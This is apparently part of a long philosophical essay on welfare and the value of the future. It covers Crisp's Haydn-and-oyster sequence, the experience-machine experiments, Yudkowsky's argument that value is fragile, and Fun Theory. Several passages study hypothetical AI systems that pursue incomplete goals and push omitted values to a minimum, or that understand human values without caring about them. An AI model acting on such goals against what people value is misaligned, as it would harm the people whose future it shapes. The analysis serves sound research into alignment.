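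| Steps from Haydn's life | Welfare per year | Length in years | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 77 | 77,000 |
| 1 | 900 | 154 | 138,600 |
| 2 | 810 | 308 | 249,480 |
| 10 | 349 | 78,848 | about 27 million |
| 110 | 0.009 | about 10³⁵ | about 9 × 10³² |

After 110 steps, each year of the soul's life is slightly worse than a year of the oyster's. If every life in the sequence is better than the one before it, and "better than" is transitive (if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A), then the last life is better than Haydn's.

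Someone who prefers Haydn's life to an oyster's life of any length therefore has to hold that at some step in the sequence, no amount of extra length, even a thousand times more years, makes up for the small drop in quality. Otherwise, the sequence would end with an oyster's life that was better than Haydn's.

One response is to accept a sharp break somewhere, but this looks arbitrary, especially when the steps are small. If each life is only one per cent less good than the last, it takes about 1,150 steps to reach the oyster, and somewhere among them there must be a life that is better than a life one per cent less good, however long the lesser life lasts. A follower of Mill may place the break where the mind can no longer follow a symphony. But that ability could also fade gradually, with the listener first missing a change of key and only much later losing the tune.

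The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued that "better than" may not be transitive. If they are right, every step from Haydn's life to the oyster's could be an improvement even though Haydn's life is better than the oyster's. But it would then be hard to say which life the soul should choose, because for every life on the list another is better. If the soul would pay a small amount for each improvement, including the final swap from the oyster's life back to Haydn's, it would end up with the life it started with and less money.

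A third possibility is that some neighbouring lives cannot be compared precisely, so neither is better, but they aren't exactly equal. Parfit explored this idea in his later work. The sequence then fails somewhere in the middle without a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable pleasures. This seems the least objectionable way to rank Haydn's life above the oyster's, but it still means giving up the belief that a large enough gain in length always makes up for a small loss in quality. Most people would probably accept that belief if they considered one step at a time.

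The remaining option is to choose the oyster's life, as McTaggart does. His theory is the simplest and the one most people find hardest to believe. Objective list theorists face the problem too, since each step in the sequence can reduce Haydn's friendships, knowledge and achievements by a tenth, along with his pleasure.

### The experience machine

The oyster's life contains almost no experience except pleasure, while the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine provides rich experiences that are disconnected from the world. He introduced the machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and revised it in 1989. It can make someone feel that she is writing a great poem or that someone loves her. In the 1989 version, she chooses whether to enter for the rest of her life, and once inside she forgets that she chose. Other people can use the machines too, so she doesn't need to stay out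 to help them. Nozick thought most of us would refuse, because we want to do things and be a certain sort of person, not only feel as if we do.

The experience machine tests whether welfare depends only on how life feels from the inside. Hedonism is the best-known theory that says it does, but the thought experiment challenges any theory on which only mental states matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that a preference for reality does not by itself prove that reality is good for us. Most people want money, but it doesn't follow that everyone should. The argument is stronger if it claims that so many people care about reality because reality is valuable. Critics therefore look for other explanations of why people care about it.

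The leading alternative explanation for why people refuse Nozick's experience machine is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013), Weijers describes experiments in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about a tenth took a free chance to swap. People might refuse the machine for a similar reason, since entering it means giving up their current life.

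### What people choose

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice. He told 72 American undergraduates that their lives so far had taken place inside a machine, and asked if they wanted to leave. There were 24 students in each of three groups, and The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results:

- 54 per cent wanted to leave when he told them nothing about their real lives.
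- 13 per cent wanted to leave when their real lives were in a maximum security prison.
- 50 per cent wanted to leave when they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

If people refused Nozick's machine only because they valued reality, we might expect most of the first and last groups to leave. But with only 24 people in a group, a result of 54 per cent is compatible with a true figure from about a third to three-quarters. De Brigard also did not test Nozick's own scenario, and his reversal introduces its own bias by making the machine the familiar option. Leaving would also mean losing every friend one had.

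*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), also by Weijers, describes a larger experiment. He gave each of a group of first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven versions of the scenario. Of the 79 who read Nozick's version, 66 (84 per cent) chose reality. About a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction.

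Weijers then tried to remove the distractions. In his final version, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened there. The students had to say what was best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. Of the 77 who answered, about 55 per cent chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent in Nozick's scenario.

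Status quo bias explains only part of that change. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) found that removing distracting details from the story raised support for the machine by about 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger added about 12, and balancing Boris's past between the machine and reality added another 12. In an earlier run with similar scenarios, 60 per cent of 124 students chose the machine for Boris when his past was balanced, compared with 48 per cent of 93 when it was not.

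Weijers's Boris would also be much happier in the machine, so someone might think that reality is good for him but that so much extra pleasure is better. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore made the two lives equally happy and long, and asked 81 people recruited online to choose between them. Seventy-three (90 per cent) chose reality. A hedonist should think the choice makes no difference. Rowland did not offer that answer, but he asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference.

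The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more serious problem. Even someone 99 per cent sure of hedonism has a reason to choose reality when she loses nothing by it, in case she is wrong. Rowland's result therefore shows that people think reality might matter, but not how much they would give up for it.

People may value reality partly because of their relationships with others. Weijers put an updated version of Nozick's choice to 140 people online, and 42 per cent said they should accept the machine. When he told another 101 that all their friends and family had already entered machines of their own, 68 per cent accepted. He concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. But this does not show that only experience matters, because wanting one's actual friends instead of perfect imitations is a way of caring about reality. In both versions the machine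 offered convincing and improved copies of everyone the person loved, and in the first version most people still refused.

Changes in the technology also affect the answers. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that 29 per cent would use the machine but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them similar pleasure. The choices differ somewhat, since someone who takes the pill still sees the real world and only feels differently about it. Philosophers are not much more reliable than other people. Löhr (2018) found that they too gave inconsistent answers to different versions. Of the philosophers who chose reality, 46 per cent had ignored or embellished the conditions, compared with 39 per cent of non-philosophers.

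Kelly Inglis's 2021 experiment comes closest to the hedonium proposal. She asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every conscious being is attached to a machine that gives constant pleasure, like a heroin high, with no simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent thought this was a good future that we should try to achieve. The rest may have been imagining boredom or addiction, which the description rules out, or judging whether it would be right to do this to everyone.

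### How far to trust the answers

In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still attributes people's reluctance to status quo bias and risk aversion. But Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that it can be rational to favour valuable things that already exist. A person who keeps an old friend when she could replace him with a slightly more entertaining one is not obviously irrational.

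The experiments show that Nozick's 1974 scenario cannot refute hedonism by itself, since modest changes to the story reverse the majority's choice. They don't support hedonism either. When Weijers described a much more enjoyable machine life, 45 per cent still chose reality for Boris. The results fit the view that contact with reality is good for people but that enough pleasure can outweigh it, though they are poor evidence for exactly how much pleasure that takes.

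Crisp's story avoids some of these difficulties, because the soul has no life to give up and no machine to distrust. But readers have human lives and can picture Haydn's much more easily than eight million years of mild contentment, so they may still be biased in his favour.

### From one life to a world

Adding up lives instead of years leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, since on the total view enough oyster lives are better than one life like Haydn's. The sequence objection also applies, with a larger population making up for each small drop in quality. Anyone who uses lexical superiority to stop the sequence within a life can also say that some number of excellent lives is better than any number of drab ones, but this reply has the same drawback.

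The justification for each step is different, however. A soul that gives up some quality of life for more years both bears the loss and receives the gain, whereas a civilisation that makes a billion faintly happy minds instead of one Haydn benefits different minds from the one that misses out. Someone could therefore accept the oyster's life for herself and still reject a world of oysters.

One can also hold the opposite combination of views. In *Value Holism*, Chappell (2011) argues that the value of a life is not the sum of the values of its moments. A 25-year-old might have to choose between living to 75 for certain and taking an even chance of living to 125 or dying at once. Both options give her 50 more years on average, but Chappell thinks she should choose the certain 50, because a second half-century would add less to her life as a whole than the first. He thinks the value of a world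 may also depend on how its lives fit together.

Some philosophers would accept this about a life but not about a world. They say a person cares how their life goes as a whole, but nobody lives through a world, so what matters is how things go for each person in it. Chappell replies that defenders of the total view cannot use this argument. They think it would be worse to leave a happy population uncreated, even though the people who never exist are not worse off. If so, a world's value must already depend on more than what individuals could complain about.

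The preference for reality carries over less directly. Someone who enters Nozick's machine leaves a world behind and has false beliefs about the one she seems to live in. Digital minds who lived together in a simulated world and knew it was simulated would have real friends and could make real discoveries. An objection to the machine therefore does not apply to every simulated future, though it may still apply to one where each mind is alone with imaginary companions.

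## A civilisation without boredom: the argument that value is fragile

Anyone who prefers Haydn's life to the oyster's cares about more than pleasure. Yudkowsky goes further and argues that a future could contain nearly everything people value and still be almost worthless because one thing was missing. His main example is boredom. In *Value is Fragile* (2009) he imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach.

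Unlike hedonium, the repeated experience can be as rich as anyone likes, such as the hour in which two old friends finally solve a problem they have worked on for years. Nobody in this future finds the repetition tedious, because nobody can be bored. Since there is nothing wrong with how this future feels, anyone who thinks it is bad must object to what it lacks.

Yudkowsky gives two more examples. One is a mind that wants the feelings of discovery, love and helping a friend, but does not care whether they have anything to do with reality, so it becomes its own experience machine. The other has every human value except concern for conscious experience, and goes on making real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. He isn't sure that this second mind is possible. He claims that more than one such omission would be fatal by itself, but not that every omission would be.

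### What boredom rules out

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom*, from the same month, lists boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the few human qualities whose loss would remove most of the expected value of the future. People want novelty in activities such as games, conversations and projects, which lie between two extremes where repetition is fine. At one extreme, nobody should want to get bored with breathing, which repeats at a low level and supports everything else. At the other, a scientist should not get bored with changing her beliefs to fit the evidence, since that one habit leads to endless different discoveries. As a first approximation, an activity is new if it still has something to teach. Playing the same level of a video game for ever is repetitive, and changing the colour of a few pixels each time would not make it new.

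Whether a life is repetitive therefore depends on how closely one looks. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that finds every game different until it watches its own code run and sees the same routines evaluating positions move after move. He also imagines aliens with different standards of repetition. Some might count a game with slightly different pixels as new, while others might look at one day in one human life and conclude that they had seen us all. "Avoid repetition" is thus an incomplete instruction, which a civilisation could follow just by changing the pixels.

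Boredom also concerns what one mind does over time. A civilisation could avoid boredom entirely and still fill the universe with exact copies of one adventurous life, because no copy would ever do the same thing twice. Objecting to that requires the separate claim that variety between lives is good in itself.

Readers of the essay questioned whether boredom matters as much to people as Yudkowsky thinks. One pointed out that plenty of people can enjoy playing the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times, while others always need the next long adventure game. Another saw no reason not to turn into "orgasmium" (hedonium) once utilitarians had met their other obligations.

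### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky never sets out the whole argument, which he says draws on about three-quarters of what he had written for the blog *Overcoming Bias*. One way to reconstruct it is:

1. A civilisation with mature technology will shape everything it can reach to fit its goals as closely as possible.
2. Human values have many parts that do not follow from one another, and boredom is one of them.
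3. If a civilisation's goals leave something out, it will spend nothing on that thing unless it helps to achieve something the goals include.
4. Variety stops helping once the civilisation has found the best experience it is likely to find.
5. So a civilisation without boredom will end up repeating one experience.
6. A future that repeats one experience has almost none of the value it could have had.
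7. So a civilisation that leaves out boredom will lose almost all the value of the future.

A critic could first deny that one goal will shape everything. A civilisation might consist of many groups with different aims, and if half the resources went to groups that still got bored, about half the value might survive. But this reply depends on some groups still getting bored. If a thousand groups shared the universe and none of them did, it would contain only a thousand experiences, each repeated endlessly.

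A critic might also expect an intelligent civilisation to notice its mistake. Yudkowsky replies that it would have made no mistake by its own standards. No observation would show the civilisation that it was wrong to be content with repetition, the way rain shows that a forecast of sun was wrong. Moral realists, who think there are facts about what is good that any careful thinker could discover, may disagree, but they would also have to explain why a civilisation that discovered such a fact would care about it.

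Some people accept all this but think a galaxy of beings with alien interests would be fine even if we could not appreciate it. Yudkowsky says he would welcome such a galaxy too, but he argues that wanting strange and varied minds to flourish is itself one of our values, and a machine that only maximizes paperclips does not share it. If nobody who shapes the future wants a varied universe, he sees no reason to expect one.

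### Whether any capable civilisation would get bored

Human boredom presumably evolved because an animal that never tried anything new would miss better food and safer places to live. One objection to Yudkowsky is therefore that any capable agent would have something like boredom, because getting stuck in a routine is a bad way to achieve almost any goal. If so, nobody needs to take special care to preserve it.

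The usual name for the underlying problem is the trade-off between exploration and exploitation: trying new options, or using the best one found so far. Suppose a civilisation will last for N periods. In each period it can try a new kind of experience, whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, or repeat the best it has found. If it tries k kinds first, the best of them will have an average quality of k/(k + 1), and the trials themselves will average one half. The expected total is

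k/2 + (N − k) × k/(k + 1),

which is greatest when k is about √(2N) − 1.

| Periods available | Periods spent exploring | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 140 | 1.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,413 | 0.14% |

The longer the civilisation lasts, the more it explores in total, but the smaller the share of its time it spends exploring. After 1,413 trials the best experience is within about a tenth of one per cent of perfect, so another trial would add almost nothing. Yudkowsky describes a paperclip-making machine that would behave in the same way, doing a lot of research at first and less as the returns fell, until it was using the best known method over and over.

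The objection is stronger if the world keeps changing. If rivals may invent new weapons, or today's best experience may be impossible tomorrow, a civilisation has to keep exploring. This could preserve some variety for as long as the competition lasts. But people might still never experience anything new, because machines without consciousness could do all the exploring. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* describes aliens who all play the most exciting level of the most exciting game ever discovered, while such machines search for a better one.

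The usefulness of exploration helps explain why we get bored, but it is weaker evidence that our successors will. People now seek novelty for its own sake, much as they enjoy sex while using birth control. A civilisation that wanted novelty only as a means would stop seeking it once it was no longer useful.

### How long a description of human values would be

To support the claim that values have many independent parts, Yudkowsky uses a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many people and cultures value for their own sake. The list has more than two dozen entries, including life, consciousness, health, pleasure, truth, understanding, beauty, love, friendship, fairness, achievement, self-expression, freedom and peace. Boredom roughly corresponds to a single entry, adventure and novelty.

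Complex value makes omissions more likely because there are more goods to leave out. If a civilisation's goals had to include 25 separate goods, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being missing, the chance that at least one was missing would be about 72 per cent. If value is also fragile, even one omission would greatly reduce the value of the future.

Some people hope that a single principle will generate the whole list, but Yudkowsky doubts it, mainly because most long descriptions have no short equivalent. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of 1,000 bytes but only about 256⁹⁹⁰ strings of 990 bytes or fewer, so fewer than one in 10²⁴ of the longer strings can have a description at least 10 bytes shorter.

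That would be decisive if human values were like a string chosen at random. But they have causes, and things with causes often have short descriptions, as the orbits of the planets do. Yudkowsky accepts that a fairly small program might pick out human values by rerunning evolution until it produced a species like ours. The program would need an unrealistic amount of computing power, and it would create and discard billions of intelligent species. He also contrasts values with factual reasoning, which he thinks has a simple core of preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. Hunter-gatherers evolved to find fruit trees, and their descendants discovered general relativity. He expects values to have no similar core that would take someone from ordinary moral problems to cosmic ones.

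In 2011 he restated the case in reply to two common reactions. Some people proposed a simple goal they thought would be enough for a very powerful AI, and others objected to constraining our creations at all. He recommended a system that would learn human values in detail and use them as the starting point for further reflection.

### What one missing good costs

Even if an omission is likely, how much value it loses depends on how goods combine. Suppose a civilisation has 10 units of resources to divide between two goods, pleasure (x) and novelty (y), but its goals include only pleasure. It will spend all 10 units on x. The table compares the result with the best possible division under two rules for combining the goods.

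| Value of the future | Best division | Best value | Value if only x counts | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(xy) | 5 and 5 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| √x + √y | 5 and 5 | 4.47 | 3.16 | 71% |

Under the first rule, each good has value only if the other is present, so leaving out either one loses everything. Under the second, each good adds its own value, so the civilisation keeps most of what it could have had. The difference grows with the number of goods. If ten goods multiply together, leaving out one still reduces the value to nothing, but if their square roots add, leaving out one loses only about 5 per cent.

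Getting the weights wrong does much less damage than leaving a good out. Suppose the true value is √(xy), but the civilisation wrongly thinks pleasure matters nine times as much as novelty and divides ten units of resources 9 to 1. The value is √(9 × 1) = 3, which is 60 per cent of the 5 it would get from an equal split. Spending only a hundredth of the resources on novelty would still give 0.995, about a fifth of the best. Yudkowsky's examples all leave a value out completely, which is the worst error in this model because it reduces the total to zero.

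The loss also depends on which good is missing. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, a post on LessWrong, argues that complex values can lead to a simple future. For example, suppose the value of the future is √x + y, so that x has diminishing returns and y does not. The best division of 10 units of resources gives a quarter of a unit to x and the rest to y, for a value of 10.25. Leaving out x reduces the value to 10, a loss of about 2 per cent. Leaving out y reduces it to 3.16, a loss of nearly 70 per cent. A person could care about dozens of things on Frankena's list and still choose a nearly uniform universe, if all but one of them took few resources to satisfy.

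The boredom case shows that value is fragile only if repeating an experience adds almost no value. The mind's superb experience is as good as anyone could wish the first time, and someone who thinks the billionth replay is just as good will regard this future as close to the best possible. So anyone who uses the case to argue for fragility has already rejected a large part of the argument for a monoculture.

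### A theorem about omitted goods

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about optimising for an incomplete goal. In its model, the world has several attributes, and a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute means lowering another. The person can tell a machine about only some of the attributes, and the machine then changes the world step by step to maximise a score based on those attributes.

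They first show that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the machine could lower one of them slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, and increase its score, so the state would not be final.

This does not yet make the outcome bad, since the lowest possible level might be tolerable. Their main theorem is that, for any level of value, however low, if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, the machine will eventually push the value of the world down to that level or below it. This does not depend on how the machine searches or which attributes the person chose to mention.

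The theorem requires that, for any chosen level of value, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Mathematically, the set of possible states worth at least u must be compact (here, closed and bounded) for every level u. If this condition fails, some incomplete goals will not reliably lead to disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds when resource use and value each add up across attributes, each further unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed minimum of resources, and the value gained per unit of resources falls towards zero.

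Suppose, for instance, that two attributes x and y can add up to at most 10, and that the value of the world is

2 − e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ.

Each attribute contributes at most 1 to the value, and extra amounts soon stop mattering. The value falls steeply when an attribute is negative. The best state is x = 5 and y = 5, with a value of 1.99. A machine that maximises only x lowers y to its minimum and uses everything this frees up to increase x.

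| Lowest possible y | Final x | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 12 | −5.39 |
| −5 | 15 | −146 |
| −10 | 20 | about −22,000 |

If y cannot go below zero, the omission loses half the value. If y can reach −10, the result is far worse than an empty world. The two goods are simply added here, so value can be fragile even when goods don't multiply.

How bad it is to leave out a good depends partly on whether that good has an opposite. Friendship can turn into hatred and welfare into suffering, so omitting them could be catastrophic. Variety seems to have no opposite, because a universe cannot be less varied than one in which every experience is the same. The theorem supports the prediction that a civilisation without boredom would reduce variety to this minimum, provided that variety uses resources the civilisation could have used for something else, but it does not show how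 bad the minimum would be.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a website that ranks content. The company cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the site's value is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with each at 5. If the ranking system counts only revenue and engagement, and the other two fall to zero but no lower, revenue and engagement each rise to about 7.1, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation of the site, total value rises at first and then falls below its starting point, whichever two goods the system counts.

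They also describe two ways to avoid the problem. A machine that keeps every unmentioned attribute at its present level can only improve things, though such a machine is hard to build. The person can also keep changing the goal as the world changes. If the machine wastes nothing and does not move too quickly, the person only needs to tell it at each stage what matters most at that point. Combining the two methods eventually leads to the best possible state.

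A civilisation could follow the second method by expanding slowly and correcting its goals whenever something seemed to be missing. This works only if somebody notices the gap, and a society that had lost its sense of boredom would see nothing to correct in a universe of replays. Yudkowsky argues more generally that if a civilisation destroys one of its values, there may be no one left who wants it back. The method can therefore restore goods that people forgot to mention, but only if they still care about them.

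### Whether something close would be good enough

Grace's comparison with describing a face suggests that learning human values from examples might produce values nearly as good as ours. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up her related point that Yudkowsky's examples differ slightly from human values in very particular ways, and tell us little about small differences in general. A mind that liked slightly less novelty than we do, or slightly different music, might produce a future that we would love.

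Defenders of fragility can answer that producing a typical face is easier than producing the best one. A system that has learned to imitate pictures of faces will mostly produce faces. If we asked for the image that a face detector rated highest out of all possible images, we might get a strange pattern that happened to trigger the detector. The detector learned mostly from ordinary images, and its ratings agreed with ours on those.

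Carlsmith considers extremal Goodhart the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. It is named after Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The true values and the slightly wrong ones agree across a limited range of familiar options. Extreme optimisation searches a far larger range, where they may no longer agree. If they don't, a top score under the wrong values is no evidence of a high score under the true ones, and the expected result is worthless if a random arrangement of matter is.

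As he points out, that is far from conclusive, because it does not explain when or why the agreement should break down. In the example of √(xy) with mistaken weights, the agreement never broke down completely, however large the budget. A civilisation that divided 10 billion units 9 to 1 would still get 60 per cent of the best value. The agreement breaks down when the wrong goal leaves out something essential or rewards something worthless.

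### What language models have changed

In his 2016 entry on complexity, Yudkowsky expected human values to be hard to learn from examples. Everyday cases might not reveal every distinction that matters, so a system could learn most of what people value and guess wrong about the rest. He also thought that an AI that seemed to produce correct moral answers from nowhere was more likely to be telling its programmers what they wanted to hear than to have found a simple core of morality.

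Language models learn by predicting large amounts of human writing, and they turned out to be good at saying what people would think of a situation. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that OpenAI's GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. This seemed to give programmers a usable statement of human values. Barnett understood Yudkowsky and others at MIRI to have expected this to be very hard to get, so he thought they should have become more optimistic. They replied that they had always expected a sufficiently capable AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty was getting it to care about them.

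Barnett's argument weakens one reason to think that a future would leave something out, because nobody has to write Frankena's list by hand and hope it is complete. The text that models learn from includes discussions of boredom, experience machines and universes full of identical bliss, which are some of the unusual cases that everyday examples miss. But this isn't evidence that human values are simple. A large language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, as we would expect if human values had no short description.

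A problem remains when a powerful system tries to get the highest possible rating from such a judge. A model whose ratings match people's on ordinary outcomes, and even on famous thought experiments, could still give its highest rating to something no person has considered. A system could also correctly predict that people would hate a repetitive universe and make one anyway. Carlsmith quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects the first such minds to be a tangle with no clearly separate goal, whose eventual values depend on the details of how they resolve their internal conflicts. Yudkowsky and Soares kept this emphasis in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that training a system to behave well does not determine what it will end up wanting.

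The dispute is therefore mostly about whether AI systems would pursue the values they can describe. It leaves open how much value a future without boredom would lose, because predicting people's judgements about repetition doesn't show whether those judgements are right.

### Human values against one another

People also differ in their values, and Carlsmith asks whether the argument counts against most humans as well as machines. Yudkowsky treats indifference to repetition and to reality as errors that could ruin the future. But some of Carlsmith's friends sincerely hold one or both attitudes. If they would still do so after careful reflection, then on Yudkowsky's view they are as dangerous to the future as a paperclip-maximizing machine.

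Classical utilitarians might split into factions with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, one wanting "hedonium-1" and another "hedonium-2". If a future built on a slightly wrong description of happiness is worthless, each faction should think the other's universe is worthless. Negative and classical utilitarians think in very similar ways, yet one group's ideal future might be empty and the other's full of bliss. Even a single person's values change a little when she reads a book or falls in love. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that nobody could trust the future to anyone except herself as she is now.

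Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion, and he thinks many people would create futures far better than paperclips. But avoiding the conclusion requires giving something up. One reply is that people would agree if they thought for long enough, which he calls a strong, convenient and so far undefended claim about human psychology. Another is that selfish and local concerns can be satisfied with limited resources, which would leave most of the universe to values that people share. In that case, an AI whose peculiar wants could also be satisfied with limited resources might be less of a threat.

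The simplest reply is that only some differences in values make value fragile. Two people who both want pleasure and novelty, but weigh them differently, would each find a lot to like in the other's universe. A pluralist with the value √(xy) and a hedonist who cares only about x disagree more. The hedonist's ideal future, with all 10 units devoted to pleasure, is worth nothing to the pluralist. The pluralist's ideal future has 5 units of pleasure, half the hedonist's maximum.

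The hedonist's loss would be much greater if the pluralist wanted pleasure only as part of a rich life and hedonium produced, say, a thousand times as much pleasure from the same resources. The hedonist would then get 5 units of pleasure out of a possible 10,000, and each would think that the other had wasted almost the whole universe.

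## Fun theory and Deep Utopia: futures designed to stay worth living

Yudkowsky's argument about boredom describes only what a future could lose. In the Fun Theory sequence, a series of essays he posted mostly in late 2008 and early 2009, he considered what a future that kept boredom would be like and why anyone would want to live there for a million years.

The LessWrong entry *Fun Theory* defines the subject as the study of how to design for fun in a future society. Yudkowsky was answering critics such as George Orwell, who had complained that nobody could imagine a utopia where people would want to live, and opponents of longer lifespans, who often argued that endless life would be boring. He was also answering people whose hopes for the future he thought were too simple, such as constant pleasure or machines that do all the work.

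His *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) condenses the series into advice for imagining a better world. He recommends picturing a typical day after everyone has settled in. A tired peasant would be delighted to hear that he never had to work again, but two months later he might be less pleased. He suggests clearing away drudgery to make room for more interesting challenges.

### Table legs and the Rubik's Cube

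In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a man called Peer lives as software and has set his program to give him new passions at random. He has written over three hundred comic operas, studied the brain for 67 years and made discoveries in group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Now he carves table legs. He has made 162,329 of them and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000.

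In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky calls this passage of the novel utterly horrifying. He argues that another table leg teaches Peer nothing he didn't learn from the earlier ones, and that a mind that changes so little hardly experiences time. He thinks a good life should keep offering experiences that teach something new.

Yudkowsky compares the table legs to a Rubik's Cube. Someone who solves the cube without help has to discover the idea of an operator, a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves most of the others in place. She may also discover that some positions are impossible to reach. Yudkowsky writes that "Learning is fun, but it uses up fun": a second scrambled cube can still be difficult and enjoyable, but it won't surprise her in the same way, and a larger cube probably won't teach her anything as basic.

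Clever minds learn faster and so use up their fun sooner, but they also have more kinds of fun available. Peer could make himself stupid enough to find every table leg a new challenge, but he would then have fewer kinds of fun, like a chimpanzee that takes longer to get bored but cannot understand a Rubik's Cube at all. The problems worth a mind's time are neither trivial nor impossible for it. As its skills improve, some problems become too easy to be interesting, while others that had been hopeless become merely very hard. Solving a Rubik's Cube, for example, makes it easier to invent group theory.

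Yudkowsky therefore wants people's abilities and challenges to grow together, at a pace that gives them time to connect what they have learned. They would usually leave each level of intelligence after exploring only a tiny part of what it offered. He compares the regret they might feel to that of a video game player who wants to slay every monster before moving on.

Making an activity easier can also remove the point of doing it. Yudkowsky imagines a future in which machines do all the work, so people play games, and other machines help them through the difficult parts, until everyone is staring at a screen that says they have won. He concludes that long-term purposes have to be good to pursue as well as good to achieve. This does not apply to urgent problems. If an alien offers to sell a cure for cancer for thirty dollars to a researcher who has spent twenty years looking for one, she should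 buy it, because the patients' suffering matters more than her enjoyment of the research.

### Help that leaves nothing to do

People also want their own choices to affect how their lives turn out. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky describes a powerful AI whose goal is for someone to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750 by himself, so it gives him $250 and leaves him alone.

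He seems to have earned nearly all the money. But if the AI had predicted that he would do nothing, it would have given him the whole million. Another AI might give him $1,000,000 and let him keep whatever he earned as well. The table compares the two policies.

| What he earns | Total if the AI tops him up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives him $1,000,000 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
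| $400,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,400,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The flat gift is four thousand times larger than $250, yet it leaves him more control over his life, because under the first policy every dollar he earns reduces the AI's gift by a dollar.

Yudkowsky sees that this is an awkward thing to want. A helper who gave the man $250 on a whim would have done the same thing as the AI, so the objection is to how the AI made its decision. He accepts this and argues that people can care about how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself.

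Yudkowsky suggests improving the rules of the world without intervening in individual lives. Gravity is the same for everyone, so people don't pray to it for special treatment as they do to gods. Instead, engineers learn how it works and build aeroplanes. A powerful AI could likewise give people a world with kinder rules that are stable and simple enough for them to use. This may not be enough if the designer can foresee every life that would follow from each set of rules and chooses the rules to produce particular lives. Yudkowsky presents his proposal only as a minimum standard for any other solution.

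### Real lovers and real discoveries

Yudkowsky also worries about the hope of replacing other people with something more convenient. *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009) discusses artificial romantic partners that suit their owners perfectly and are not conscious. He thinks love is probably the most complicated thing people do, because brains are complicated and sympathy ties two people's feelings together. If everyone retreated to an artificial partner, human life would become simpler. He imagines men settling one side of the galaxy and women the other, each with their own artificial partners.

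One reader answered that an artificial partner need not be simple, since a chess computer can be a harder opponent than any human. If the designers made the partner demanding enough, the argument from complexity would fail. Yudkowsky would then have to rely on the claim that it matters whether the partner is conscious.

Yudkowsky had already defended that kind of preference in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and would be so much more fun that real science could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would make sure never to take them.

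Yudkowsky rejects the claim that people do science only because it makes them happy, since an action can have a welcome effect that is not the main reason for it. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing an essay, he may want to finish the essay as well as stop the pain. Even if happiness played a part in every choice, or mattered most to us, it would not follow that we value nothing else.

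A screensaver that produces beautiful pictures in a locked room seems worthless to him because nobody experiences them. For full value, he wants both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it. People who refuse the experience machine may want the same combination.

### Whether fun runs out

If a good life needs endless novelty, there may not be enough. The simplest way to estimate the supply is to count the states a mind can be in. A mind with N bits of memory has 2ᴺ possible states. If it passed through a thousand new states every second for 10¹⁰⁰ years, it would use about 3 × 10¹¹⁰ of them. To have that many, it would need only 368 bits of memory, about as much as 46 typed characters take up. If a human brain stores 10¹⁵ bits, the number of its possible states has about 300 trillion digits.

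Nearly all of these states would be worthless as experiences. Most would presumably be noise, just as most arrangements of black and white dots look like static. Many others would differ too little to matter. For example, there are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another, and each gives a separate fact, but someone who knows long multiplication gains no further insight from working through them. Yudkowsky imagines a civilisation that has run out of deeper insights and can only look forward to learning facts like 845 × 109 = 92,105.

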